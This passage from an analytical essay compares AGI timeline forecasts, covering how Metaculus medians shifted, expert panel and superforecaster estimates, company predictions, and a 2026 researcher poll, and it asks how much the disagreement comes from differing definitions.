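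Metaculus users have erred in both directions. Anthony (2020) posed the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. By July 2023 users were predicting January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median soon after the question was posed, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). Later copies of that Metaculus question and of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) show how the medians moved after that.

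| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| Winter of 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In December 2024, the median forecast for weakly general AI was 11 December 2026, three days after Goertzel's joking guess of his birthday. Kanai's guess of 2030, also a joke, matches the latest median forecast for general AI.

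The forecast date of January 2026 passed, and the question was still open in July. One missed median is weak evidence of bad judgement, because a good forecaster's medians should prove too early about half the time. But from 2023 until late 2025, the forecast date for weakly general AI stayed about two years away. The question's unusual criteria may partly explain this. Companies have little reason to enter a single system for this particular set of tests, so users could be right about what AI can do and still give too early a date.

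According to older research cited by Sarma and colleagues, forecasters also tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years in the future, no matter when they are asked. That research used limited data, and AI Impacts' surveys don't fit the pattern well, because the predicted wait fell by 27 years instead of staying about the same.

Individual forecasters have changed direction more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) finds that people moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 only Benjamin Todd did so. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Its author notes that rational forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds, because their current forecasts should already reflect any change they expect. The swings suggest that people react strongly to the latest models.

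The institute's experts changed their forecasts less. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Their average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Across the panel, 15% of people raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

Some companies have forecast dates that are now close. Sarma and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, from March 2025, that powerful AI systems would emerge in "late 2026 or early 2027". Amodei has described what he means by powerful AI in some detail, so critics will at least be able to argue item by item about whether the prediction came true. His own wording is that it "could come as early as 2026", which nothing that happens in 2026 can prove wrong.

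### How much of the disagreement is about words?

Some forecasts clearly differ because forecasters are predicting different things. Metaculus's two medians are about three years apart, and the questions differ mainly in how hard their tests are. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the researcher is talking about what a system can do and the economist about what people do with it.

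Alexander quantifies this second gap, giving only an even chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. If he had defined AGI by its use in offices, his date might have been about a decade later, even with the same beliefs about the technology.

The 20-year gap between Metaculus's forecast of November 2030 and the institute's of 2050 is harder to break down by cause. The institute's standard is much stricter, and most of the panel has to agree that a system has met it. The forecasters also differ, since Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and Sarma and colleagues warn that such groups may lean towards technology enthusiasts. But the institute's superforecasters gave 2047, only three years before the experts, so general forecasting skill doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, and the difference in definitions probably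 explains most of it.

Other forecasts differ even though their definitions are nearly the same. Alexander and the institute both define AGI in terms of AI that can do almost all office work, but he gives even odds of it by 2034 and the panel by around 2057. The institute's higher standard for quality, its limit on cost and the need for agreement should each add some years. Together they are unlikely to add 23, so a good part of the gap must come from disagreement about how fast the technology will improve.

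The clearest evidence that experts disagree about more than definitions comes from a 2025 survey, in which the institute asked when AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. The question leaves almost no room for argument about what counts as success, yet one quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Navier–Stokes is on the list, so if mathematicians accept the solution that OpenAI proposed in September 2026, the first group's forecasts will look much better.

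AI Impacts found that wording can shift a survey's median forecast by half a century, which is more than most forecasters differ from each other. But that gap concerns dates late in this century, so for someone deciding what to do before 2050, disagreement about facts matters at least as much. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

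In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it was impossible. The researchers also disagreed about whether existing methods are enough, with 52.4% saying AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% saying current methods were enough, and 26.2% saying they might be.

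The poll is too small to treat its percentages as the view of the whole field. About 68 of the 103 respondents said that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and about 54 said that it needed a breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 people must have said both, and most of them presumably expect the breakthrough very soon. Lasting learning is an obvious candidate, but the reported results don't show what kind of breakthrough they had in mind. Nobody can reliably predict when a discovery will come, so a forecast that depends on one should have a wide range, though perhaps not as wide as Stanley's.
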